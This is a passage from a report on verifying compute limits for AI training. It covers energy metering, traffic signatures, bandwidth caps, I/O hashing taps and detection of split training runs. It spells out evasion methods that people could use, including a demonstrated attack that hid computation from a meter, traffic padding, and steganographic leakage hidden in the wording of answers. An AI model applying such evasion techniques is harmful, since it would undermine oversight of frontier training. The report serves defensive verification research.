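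These limits hold only if the meter is accurate and beyond the owner's control. The declared work must also have run in the declared format, which the verifier has to confirm by other means. If the owner never ran it, all the energy and chip time attributed to it would be available for hidden work.

The same work uses more energy when the chip is hot, and some data takes more energy to process than other data. To avoid accusing honest owners, the verifier has to accept any total up to the highest that the declared work could have produced. A dishonest owner can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the difference for hidden operations.

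Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy left over allows hidden work of at most s × h + b, where

s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

b = (P_high − P_low) / (r_hidden × F)

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest extra energy per hidden operation. P_high and P_low are the upper and lower limits of the chip's overhead, the power it draws apart from computing. F is the chip's peak speed in the declared format.

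Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves at most 1 − h of the period free, and hidden work may use a faster format. If γ is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one, then

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

More declared work gives the owner more energy to hide behind but less free time. As long as b is smaller than γ, the verifier's worst case is where the two limits meet:

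h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work uses 16-bit floating point, which consumed 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip with no program loaded to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for meter error at each end widens the range to 41.2 watts.

To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers filled ten-second windows with a fixed burst of declared work, a varying number of extra 8-bit multiplications of zeros, and idle time. Each extra operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes idle energy that the chip would have used anyway.

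The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit floating point and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The other two values are

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

(The picojoules and trillions in b cancel out.) The worst case is a β of 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity.

The declared work at that level could need as much as 287 watts or as little as 144. That difference, plus the 41 watts of uncertain overhead, could give the owner about 184 watts for hidden computation. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 361 trillion operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's peak in the declared format. The chip can fit that many into the time left over from the declared work only because it processes 8-bit integers twice as fast as the declared format.

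A more precise meter would barely help. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% as common accuracy classes for billing meters. Even at 0.5%, the error on the highest permitted reading of 388 watts is about 2 watts, while the owner can exploit 184 watts.

Newer chips have faster number formats that the owner could use for hidden computation. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), a B200 reached 3,851 trillion operations per second with 8-bit floating point and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit. If 16-bit work runs at half the 8-bit speed, γ could be 4. Nobody has measured s and b on a B200, but with the A100's values, a γ of 4 would raise the worst case to about 1.56.

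### An attack that worked

The figure of 1.16 combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and a single schedule may not be able to achieve all three. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried to hide computation from the meter, using a second A100.

Each test compared an honest ten-second run with a cheating one. The honest run did a fixed number of declared 16-bit operations on data that took more energy to process, then idled. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, then filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work until it had used about as much energy as the honest run. A cheating run passed if it used less energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations.

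| Share of capacity used by declared work | Hidden work that passed | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 of a machine | 0.47 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 | 0.72 |

At the lowest level, the honest runs averaged 1,291 joules and the cheating runs 1,279, a difference of 0.9%. The largest attack passed narrowly, as the repeat that used the most energy was below the alarm threshold by only 0.86% of the honest average.

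When declared work exceeded about 24%, the researchers' programs were too slow to fit everything into ten seconds. They reached 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit, well short of the published peaks. Using these speeds in the formula reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91, but an owner with better software could get closer to the peaks.

A demonstrated attack hid 0.41 of a machine, so at least that much can be hidden. The formula gives 1.16 as the most that any schedule could hide, but only within the ranges the researchers measured. During the tests of energy per operation, the chip's power management kept the clock within 3%, but an owner could lower the clock and the voltage. That would widen the range for declared work and might let hidden work use less energy, so 1.16 is not a safe limit against an owner who controls the clock.

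The largest attack hid 0.41 of a machine's worth of operations, but the energy it hid would have been enough for only about 0.09 of a machine's worth of useful work, so it doesn't show that anyone can hide 0.41 of a machine's worth of training. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about as much as multiplying zeros. Kimpson and colleagues also measured useful work, using one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, on real text. They converted the layer to 8-bit integers, but it still had to rescale its numbers and do part of its work in 16 bits. It used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules per operation, depending on the shape of the input. The 0.09 estimate uses the lower figure.

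Even that work was not training, because it included no backward pass or optimizer update. Optimizer updates mostly move data, so they probably use more energy per operation, which would let the owner hide less training for the same energy.

### What further checks add

A verifier with more information can narrow the ranges. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the effect of adding one check or assumption at a time, so each row below includes those in the rows above it. The last column applies β to 100,000 H100s, each running for 90 days at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured β for an H100 or a fleet.

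| Check or assumption | Condition behind it | β | Hidden operations not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier meters energy and checks the number format | The declared work really ran | 1.16 | 8.9 × 10^26 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work | It knows the owner's clock speed and memory use, and its own chips match to within 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Hidden work is useful | It costs at least as much as the cheaper Pythia test | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
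| The chip is never cold | A program and its data stay loaded throughout | 0.059 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

Re-running the work on trusted chips measures how much energy it actually uses, including the effect of the data. The uncertainty about declared work then shrinks from 1.09 picojoules per operation to the difference in energy use between the two parties' hardware. Results from three other A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but different models, firmware or cooling could make the difference larger. If it were 0.2 picojoules per operation, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

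Clock speed matters more than this gap. Suppose a job uses 2.19 picojoules per operation on the verifier's chip. If the owner ran it at a lower clock speed and voltage, it might have used only 1.46, and the owner could use the saved energy for hidden work. The formula then gives a β of about 1, so re-running the job achieves very little. Re-running also requires access to the owner's code and data, which is hard to justify for such a small gain.

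Verifiers currently have no way to measure a chip's clock speed that the owner can't falsify. Kimpson and colleagues suggest signed readings from the chip, a rule that fixes the clock speed, or an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions. The antenna wouldn't depend on the owner's software, but they leave testing it to future work. Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, since each chip model has a set voltage for each clock speed.

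The assumption about useful work is easier to adopt because it needs no equipment. By the same formula, it would reduce β from 1.16 to about 0.40 if applied after the format check without re-running anything. That is close to the 0.34 that re-running achieves under better conditions. But the assumption rests on two tests of one layer. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work uses as much energy, and an owner has a strong incentive to look for a method that uses less.

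They also consider an owner who hides only 16-bit work, since they regard 8-bit integers as unsuitable for training a frontier model. This lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work. The assumption may not hold for newer chips, which handle 8-bit and 4-bit floating point directly.

Most of the final 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted reading of the overhead would halve that figure to 0.030. At 0.059, the owner of the 100,000 chips could hide more than four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The check could rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time only if the fleet had fewer than about 22,000 chips.

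### From one chip to a building

Metering a whole building adds uncertainty that these figures don't include. Parshall estimates that an H100 with its share of the server draws about one kilowatt, and that cooling adds 30% to 110%. If cooling varied by ten percentage points for reasons the verifier couldn't check, measured power would vary by about 100 watts per chip, more than twice the overhead range on the A100. Metering only the chips avoids this, but Baker and colleagues note that it may require thousands of sensors and changes to the servers.

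An owner with many machines can also hide computation by misreporting which machine ran which job. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. In fact each server ran the other job, so the owner has all the declared results plus 100 undeclared units of each job. The verifier could reject any declaration in which swapping the jobs would have got more done. That works for two servers, but Kimpson and colleagues describe how to calculate β for a whole facility as an open question.

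Energy records are more useful for ruling out small sites. At the 2.7 picojoules per FLOP of the Apertus run, training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 74 gigawatt-hours. A site that draws one megawatt all year uses less than 9 gigawatt-hours, so it couldn't have hosted the whole run in that year unless its chips were more than eight times as efficient. Disguising the workload doesn't change this limit, but the verifier would have to calculate it for the most efficient chips and number formats available. A small site could also still host part of a split run.

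They can also help find chips that the owner never declared. For this, the verifier only needs to detect unexplained power use, whatever the chips are computing. Parshall describes how grid companies compare the reading from a meter on a supply line with the total from the meters further down it. A gap points to a hidden load. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro used this method to cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall suggests combining it with meters inside declared data centres, to limit how much power an owner could divert to undeclared chips on the same site.

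## Network traffic and how far it can be disguised

Network traffic looks more promising than total energy use as evidence of training, because copies of a model that train together have to exchange updates, while copies that serve customers don't need to. The difference in traffic is enormous for ordinary training, but it shrinks when the owner uses newer training methods that communicate far less.

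### Bytes per step

Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on H100s. For most of the run, each copy of the model occupied a group of 128 chips, or a "pod". At two bytes per gradient, a pod has to send

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

in every training step, and it receives the same amount back as averaged gradients. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so the traffic averages 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

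A pod that serves the same model to customers exchanges only text with the outside. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta's published speeds suggest that 128 chips could read about 40,000 prompt tokens a second, or 85 kilobytes a second. Generating answers takes about 17 kilobytes a second. Training therefore moves about 1.5 million times as much data in and out of a pod as reading prompts does.

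Traffic inside a pod differs little between training and inference. In both, chips that share a copy of this model pass each token from layer to layer as 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. Some serving systems also process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, so they have to send the cache between the two groups. The verifier therefore has to measure traffic between pods and know which chips belong to which pod.

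### What an observer could measure

The table compares ordinary training with inference. The last column gives Scher and Thiergart's view of how hard each measurement would be for an owner to fake. These are judgements based on published research and discussions with experts, not experimental results.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Inference | Resistance to faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume between pods | Hundreds of gigabytes per step | Mostly text | Could be good, with well-designed limits and strong security |
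| Volume within a server | Heavy | Heavy | May not distinguish the two in the first place |
| Timing | Many chips start and pause together | Follows customer demand | Poor, since faking probably costs little performance |
| Direction | Forward and backward through the layers | Mostly forward | Unclear |
| Which chips communicate | Each copy with other copies | Mainly chips that share a copy | No separate judgement |
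| Traffic leaving the site | Little, if the run uses one site | Prompts and answers | No separate judgement |

The poor rating for timing makes sense because these networks have so much spare capacity. If each of the pod's chips has a 400-gigabit link, the pod could send a whole step's gradients in about an eighth of a second. Spread evenly over the step, the same data would use only 2% of the links' capacity. The operations in a training step have to run in a certain order, so the traffic can't be spread perfectly evenly, but the chip owner could still make the burst much less sharp.

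The direction of traffic could help distinguish training from generation when an owner divides a model by layers, with early layers on some chips and later layers on others, because only training sends error signals back to earlier layers. Scher and Thiergart suggest blocking these signals with network equipment that lets data flow only one way, which would probably need a custom design. The equipment would also need an exception for generation, because each new token has to return to the first layer. A token contains very little data, so a very slow return path would be enough.

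Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think devices outside the chip could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. But they list the central task of showing from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the work its owner claims as an unsolved problem. The high detection rates for disguised training on several chips don't show whether this can be done, because the counters used in those tests did not measure the links between chips.

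### Training that rarely communicates

Sharing gradients at every step requires fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home-speed internet connections would take 5,000 years. Low-communication training avoids the problem by letting each copy of the model train alone for many steps before it shares anything.

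In DiLoCo, the best-known method, M copies start from the same weights. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, then reports how far its weights have moved. The average movement is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (w_start − w_m)

where w_start is the shared starting point and w_m is the weights of copy m after its H steps. A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, and every copy continues from there. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, and compressing the updates reduces it further.

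By late 2025, researchers had tried such methods on models with up to 10 billion weights and cut traffic by a factor of up to 500, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). The results from 2026 are larger.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Reduction in traffic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 141 billion | About 100 times less bandwidth | Matched ordinary training |
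| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Updates 146 times smaller, sent every 30 steps | Close to similar models, but without a controlled comparison |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Data passed between layers 64 times smaller | Unknown, because the run was too short |

The first row is the best evidence on quality, because *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with training on chips divided into eight independent groups, using comparable models. For models with 5 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, training in groups gave average scores of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

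*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs with a full training budget. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed to each update over the internet, each with at least eight B200 chips. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, a twentieth of the European threshold. The model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, slightly above two centrally trained models of similar size, but it scored below both on four of the seven tests. The models also differed in their data and training methods, so the scores don't measure how much training over the internet reduced learning. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, describes the result as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

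In *Orion-100B*, Cruz instead divides the model itself. Each of three copies ran on 16 single A100s spread over five data centres, and compression shrank each transfer between them from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Training ran about 65% as fast as on chips in one place, before counting the pauses to synchronise the copies. The company 0G describes DiLoCoX, a system for models with 107 billion weights, but its headline result of 357 times the throughput of ordinary synchronisation over slow links does not measure model quality.

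The usual drawback is that copies drift apart while they train alone. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that longer gaps between exchanges make the averaged update less like the one from closely synchronised training, so the model gets worse. Scher and Thiergart cite a model with 150 million weights that did about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges, and one with 1.1 billion weights that fell slightly behind at 125 steps and further behind at 500. The good results at 9 billion weights came with much shorter gaps, so they don't show that a frontier model could tolerate very rare exchanges.

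### What is left to detect

Low-communication training most weakens the measurement that looked strongest, the volume of traffic between pods. Over 30 ordinary steps, a copy of a 72-billion-weight model would send 4,320 gigabytes of gradients. The compression that Lidin and colleagues describe implies that each participant instead sent an update of about 2 gigabytes, roughly 2,200 times less.

Incoming traffic fell much less, because each participant downloaded everyone else's updates. With 20 participants, that comes to about 37 gigabytes, only about a 115-fold reduction. These volumes are approximate. The paper reports an average pause of only 70 seconds, but at the link speeds it gives, the downloads would take about ten minutes.

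The heavy exchanges still happen inside each group. Each of Douillard and colleagues' eight groups is an ordinary training job. If an owner divided 29,000 chips among eight groups, each would still have more than 3,600 chips communicating in the usual way. But a group can be as small as one server, as in the 72-billion-weight run, and then all the heavy traffic stays inside the server, where inference traffic is heavy too.

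That run still alternated between 20 minutes of computing and a pause of about a minute to exchange updates. A verifier could look for such a cycle over several days. Decoupled DiLoCo makes such a cycle harder to find because it divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step in the background, and the groups don't wait for each other.

A map of which machines communicate may not help either. Lidin and colleagues' participants exchanged updates through commercial cloud storage instead of connecting directly, so an observer of one site would have seen only traffic to and from a storage company.

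To tell training from chatbot traffic by outgoing volume, a verifier would have to measure the chatbot's answers before they are packaged for streaming. A training update of 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes averages about 1.6 megabytes per second, some 90 times the volume of text that a pod of 128 chips generates. But Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that chatbot services often stream each token to the customer in about 200 bytes of packaging. At the pod's 8,000 tokens per second, the packaging alone comes to 1.6 megabytes per second, about the same as the training update.

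Developers also have honest reasons to train this way. In Douillard and colleagues' simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent hardware failures, the chips spent 58% of their time on useful work in ordinary training and 88% when split into eight independent groups. If developers adopt such methods for reliability, light traffic between groups will be normal, and an owner who wants to hide training will get this disguise without extra effort.

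### Padding and encryption

An owner can also add meaningless traffic, which fills the quiet periods between exchanges and can make every pod look alike. On a fast internal network, sending 131 gigabytes per second from every pod, whether or not it is training, would use only the 2% of link capacity calculated above.

Padding can only increase traffic, so it can't bring a run's traffic below what the training method needs. Padding inference pods makes them look more like training pods, which might confuse a classifier or trigger too many alarms to investigate, but it doesn't help an owner who has to stay under a traffic limit.

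Encryption hides what the chips send, but not how much, when or to which address. Encrypted gradients and encrypted inference data look equally random, so a verifier tapping the network can't tell them apart by content unless the owner hands over the keys. The verifier also can't treat encryption as suspicious, because data centres already encrypt traffic for ordinary security reasons.

Recognising training from bursts, directions or connections relies on traffic patterns that the owner can change. The alternatives are to limit how much data can move or to check the data itself.

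### Capping bandwidth between pods

Scher and Thiergart propose giving the chips in each pod fast links to each other and only a very slow link to everything else. A physical switch would set that outside link to either its normal speed, around 400 gigabits per second, or about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch without seeing the owner's code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in one to two years.

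The illustrative cap of 1 megabit per second is based on the assumption that low-communication training could make updates 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer. The 405-billion-weight model would then need to exchange about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13 megabytes per second. The cap allows 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow the run about a hundredfold but still leave room for the 85 kilobytes of prompts that a pod can read each second.

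So far, the 2026 results are within that allowance. Lidin and colleagues reduced outgoing traffic about 2,200-fold, while Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction. At 1 megabit per second, uploading one 2-gigabyte update would take more than four hours, compared with 21 minutes for a whole round of that run. Training would be at least 12 times slower, and more than 200 times slower if each pod had to download all the other updates separately. An owner could reduce the delay by exchanging updates less often, but this would impair learning by an amount that is unknown for models of this size.

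Splitting the model by layers doesn't easily get around the cap. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a large model spread over 128 pods could train on only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, which is more compression than Cruz's 64-fold. The original Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

The cap restricts honest owners more than the figures for text suggest. Loading the 405-billion-weight model into a pod under the cap would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. If an owner used these openings to exchange training updates, then at 6.2 seconds per step the copies would train alone for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the tests Scher and Thiergart cite. The verifier could also block outgoing data while the fast link is open, since loading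 a model doesn't require sending anything out.

Images, audio and video may not fit under the cap. Streamed text with its packaging would need 1.6 megabytes per second, about 13 times what the slow link allows, so the owner would have to add the packaging outside the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods for text only and supervising the others more closely.

The cap also doesn't restrict work that fits inside one pod, such as fine-tuning, or slow the generation of synthetic training data, which needs little communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that the cap could stop working if generating this data came to account for most of the cost of training. The cap also fails if the pods have another way to communicate. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 megabits per second, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio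 signals.

### Re-running samples from a tap

A tap that records the data itself lets the verifier ignore the traffic's shape. The owner declares the job, including the model, inputs and code. A small cluster that both sides trust then repeats part of the job and compares the results with what the tap recorded. Padding fails this test unless the declared job would have produced it, and changing the timing has no effect. The test also works on encrypted traffic if the owner has to give the trusted cluster the keys.

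The verifier doesn't need to repeat everything. If a fraction p of the recorded messages doesn't match the declared work, and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of records are false, and checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one. If hidden training accounted for 1% of the records, about 300 checks would give a similar chance. This assumes that the hidden work's traffic passes a tap and that a re-run can reliably expose it.

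A tap between servers can't record traffic that stays within one server, so small fine-tuning runs could escape it. If a group of chips in a low-communication training run fits in a single server, the tap would record only the updates that group exchanges with others. Taps on the links inside servers would record more, but there are many more of those links and they carry much more data.

Re-running a job can also give slightly different results, because rounding depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. If the verifier tolerates these differences, the owner could hide a little data in them. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many inference systems reproduce their results bit for bit when these conditions are the same. The owner would therefore have to record the conditions as well as the inputs.

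Baker and colleagues also want researchers to design or identify suitable taps and to build clusters that both sides can physically secure. A tap on internal traffic can capture the owner's most valuable secrets, including parts of the model, so an agreement would have to keep the recordings away from the verifier's staff and computers.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues place their device at the edge of the data centre, where there is much less traffic. It hashes the data passing in each direction and sends the verifier only the hashes, which the verifier can't use to reconstruct the data. The owner stores the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the matching data, which a separate secure facility compares with the declared work. The owner can't substitute other data because its hash would be different.

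An owner might try to smuggle information out in parts of the traffic that the hash doesn't cover, such as header fields that can hold almost any value or the length of the gaps between messages. The device therefore overwrites those header fields with random numbers and releases messages on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither party controls the result.

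The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The owner can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that nobody has altered them.

Encryption doesn't defeat the device, which normally sits behind the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic. If the data stays encrypted beyond that point, the device hashes the encrypted version and the owner has to keep the keys for later checks.

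This method is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the site. It doesn't depend on the shape of the traffic, but it doesn't observe the computing, so an owner could train a model and use it entirely on one site without sending anything undeclared through the device. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps on the internal network could help with this, and they plan to describe them separately. They have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

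Some information would still leak out. An owner could pretend that hardware had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a code, but this would carry only about a kilobit a day. The largest leak is in the wording of the answers. Because re-runs don't match perfectly, an owner can slightly influence the choice of words without being caught, hiding about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

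A leak of 40 megabits per second would also be enough for low-communication training. A participant in the 72-billion-weight run sent about 12 megabits per second on average, and the device doesn't restrict hidden messages coming in. The 40-megabit figure assumes that all the chips are serving customers at full capacity and that the owner controls every answer. If 29% of them were training instead, the others could still leak about 28 megabits per second. So a large site might be able to contribute to a run spread over several sites despite the gateway. Exact re-runs would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a frontier model's results repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

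## Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

An owner can also leave each chip's work unchanged and split the run into parts that each look too small to matter. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into smaller ones so that the bank doesn't report it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) was an early paper to apply the idea to AI.

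Splitting a run doesn't change the owner's legal duties, because the laws count all the training that goes into a model. But a provider or inspector who sees only one part of the run may have no reason to look further.

### One run as many jobs

Suppose cloud providers must report every training job of 10^25 FLOP or more, and a customer wants to do the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example, which takes 100 days on about 29,000 chips.

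The simplest way to split a run is over time. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, so that a run can resume after a failure. The customer can stop a job before it reaches the reporting threshold and continue from the checkpoint under another account or with another provider. Eleven jobs of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP add up to just over 10^26 FLOP.

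Splitting the run adds little time because only the checkpoint has to move, and the model learns exactly as it would in an undivided run. For a model with 405 billion weights, storing each weight and its two running averages at four bytes apiece makes a checkpoint of about 4.9 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link transfers that in six or seven minutes, so the ten handovers take little more than an hour in total.

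Splitting the run among sites that train at the same time is harder, because the sites have to combine what they learn. Low-communication methods make this possible over ordinary links, but some learning is lost. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group of chips to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run in N parts needs about

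N^0.195

times as much compute, which comes to six times for 10,000 parts.

The extra compute makes each part larger, so the customer needs more parts than they would get by dividing the original run's compute by the threshold. With 11 parts, each would have to perform 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The customer needs at least 18 parts, which raises the number of chips for the run from 29,000 to 51,000. These estimates of 18 parts and 51,000 chips may be too high, since Douillard and colleagues nearly matched ordinary training using eight groups.

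| Split | Jobs | Chips per job | Length of each job | FLOP per job | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29,000 | 100 days | 10^26 | 69 million |
| Over time | 11 | 29,000 | 9 days | 9.1 × 10^24 | 69 million |
| Among sites | 18 | 2,800 | 100 days | 9.8 × 10^24 | 122 million |
| Both | 198 | 2,800 | 9 days | 8.9 × 10^23 | 122 million |

To measure the whole run, a verifier has to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time for each job, then add the results across accounts, providers and months. The hard part is identifying which of a cloud's many thousands of jobs belong to the same run.

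### How a verifier could add up the parts

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a procedure for detecting training runs that have been split to stay below a threshold. They base it on assumptions about what providers can record, and have not tested it on real records.

Each provider first sorts its jobs using limits on three quantities: total operations, operations per second, and the data rate between servers. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training, and the provider excludes the rest.

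Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, so that the small parts of a split run still count. They would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the speed limit would be about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 2,600 chips in the example. The 198 jobs in the last row of the table each use less than 10^24 FLOP, but they run slightly faster than this speed limit and need fast links between their servers, so they would count as potential training.

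The verifier then adds up each customer's remaining jobs. It always counts jobs that run one after another, but counts jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds the speed limit, inspectors investigate the customer.

Seferis and Fist consider splitting a run over time the most practical option for an evader, because it hardly changes the technical side of the run. They think it is easy to detect for the same reason. The chips still work at the same speed, so a provider that would have noticed the undivided run should also notice its parts.

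They argue that the parallel parts of a split run would stand out even if they exchanged only a thousandth of the usual traffic between copies of a model, because a training run inside one data centre has little reason to communicate with the outside. The low-communication tests they cite used only four servers of eight chips each. Much larger low-communication runs have since succeeded, so this part of the argument is now weaker.

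They also argue that masking can only add activity, not reduce the compute, speed or data rate that training needs. This is right for total compute, but throttling reduces speed and low-communication training reduces the data rate, although the owner then needs more time, chips or data.

The aim is to delay a hidden run rather than make it impossible. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and they regard a run of three years or more as effectively safe because the frontier will have advanced by then. Even the 740-day limit that Rahman calculates for slower AI progress is well short of three years.

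Seferis and Fist admit that the procedure fails in one case, when parts of a model can train almost independently. Some models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A developer could train the experts separately and join them in a short final run, so that large amounts of data would move only at the beginning and the end. Researchers have tried this on small models, but Seferis and Fist know of no comparable result for frontier models.

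### What the total can miss

The procedure needs each provider to recognise training on its own chips. The three limits mostly pick out large customers, whether or not they are training. A company with enough chips can exceed even 10^26 operations by serving a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies work at this scale, so inspectors could visit them all. But the inspectors would still have to tell training from inference, and disguises make that harder.

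The verifier could also miss a run split into very small parts. An eight-chip server working alone performs about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days and has no fast links to other servers, so the verifier would exclude it at the sorting stage and never add it to the total. The main protection is the cost of the extra chips. By the extrapolation above, a 10^26 FLOP run on single servers would need about 210,000 chips, seven times as many as an undivided run. The model, its gradients and its running averages would also have to fit in one server.

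As written, the procedure counts only jobs that are running or already submitted, so a customer could stay below the threshold by submitting each job after the previous one had finished. Providers would also need to keep finished jobs in the count for years, because a customer can resume training from an old checkpoint.

The verifier adds up jobs customer by customer, so its weakest point is probably establishing who each customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* warns that shell companies could hide a customer's real owner. A run split among eighteen apparently unrelated companies with 2,800 chips each would show up as eighteen separate totals. But few companies rent 2,800 chips for months. Heim and colleagues suggest checking those that do as banks check high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the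 people who ultimately control them.

Providers could link the companies by comparing traffic records. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest looking at the volume of data and the internet addresses involved, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They also doubt that regular exchanges will reveal a run. INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes, and its developers could have delayed each exchange by a few training steps to disrupt the pattern. Addresses help less when the parts communicate through commercial cloud storage, as they did in the 72-billion-weight run.

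A provider can fairly easily find a run spread across its own data centres, according to Heim and colleagues, but no provider can see all of a run spread across several companies. Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using codes instead of customers' names. They think this is technically easy and that the main obstacle is getting governments with different laws to cooperate.

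The number of providers also limits splitting. Heim and colleagues note that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above today's largest models, a customer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host frontier training. This limit holds only while the threshold keeps up with the frontier, and only if each provider can link a customer's accounts. Even then, a customer could split a run 1.5 times the threshold between just two providers.

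A developer could also wait instead of splitting a run into many jobs. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match the 10^26 FLOP run with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would need only two jobs in the example. If regulators lowered the threshold to compensate, providers would have many more jobs to check.

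### What became of the cloud proposals

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers would record how fast each customer computes, as well as the total computation, to expose runs split over time. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that so few companies own large amounts of compute that a government could monitor them fairly easily, using a programme for sharing information between providers.

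In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models. Heim and colleagues wanted similar record-keeping for domestic frontier developers.

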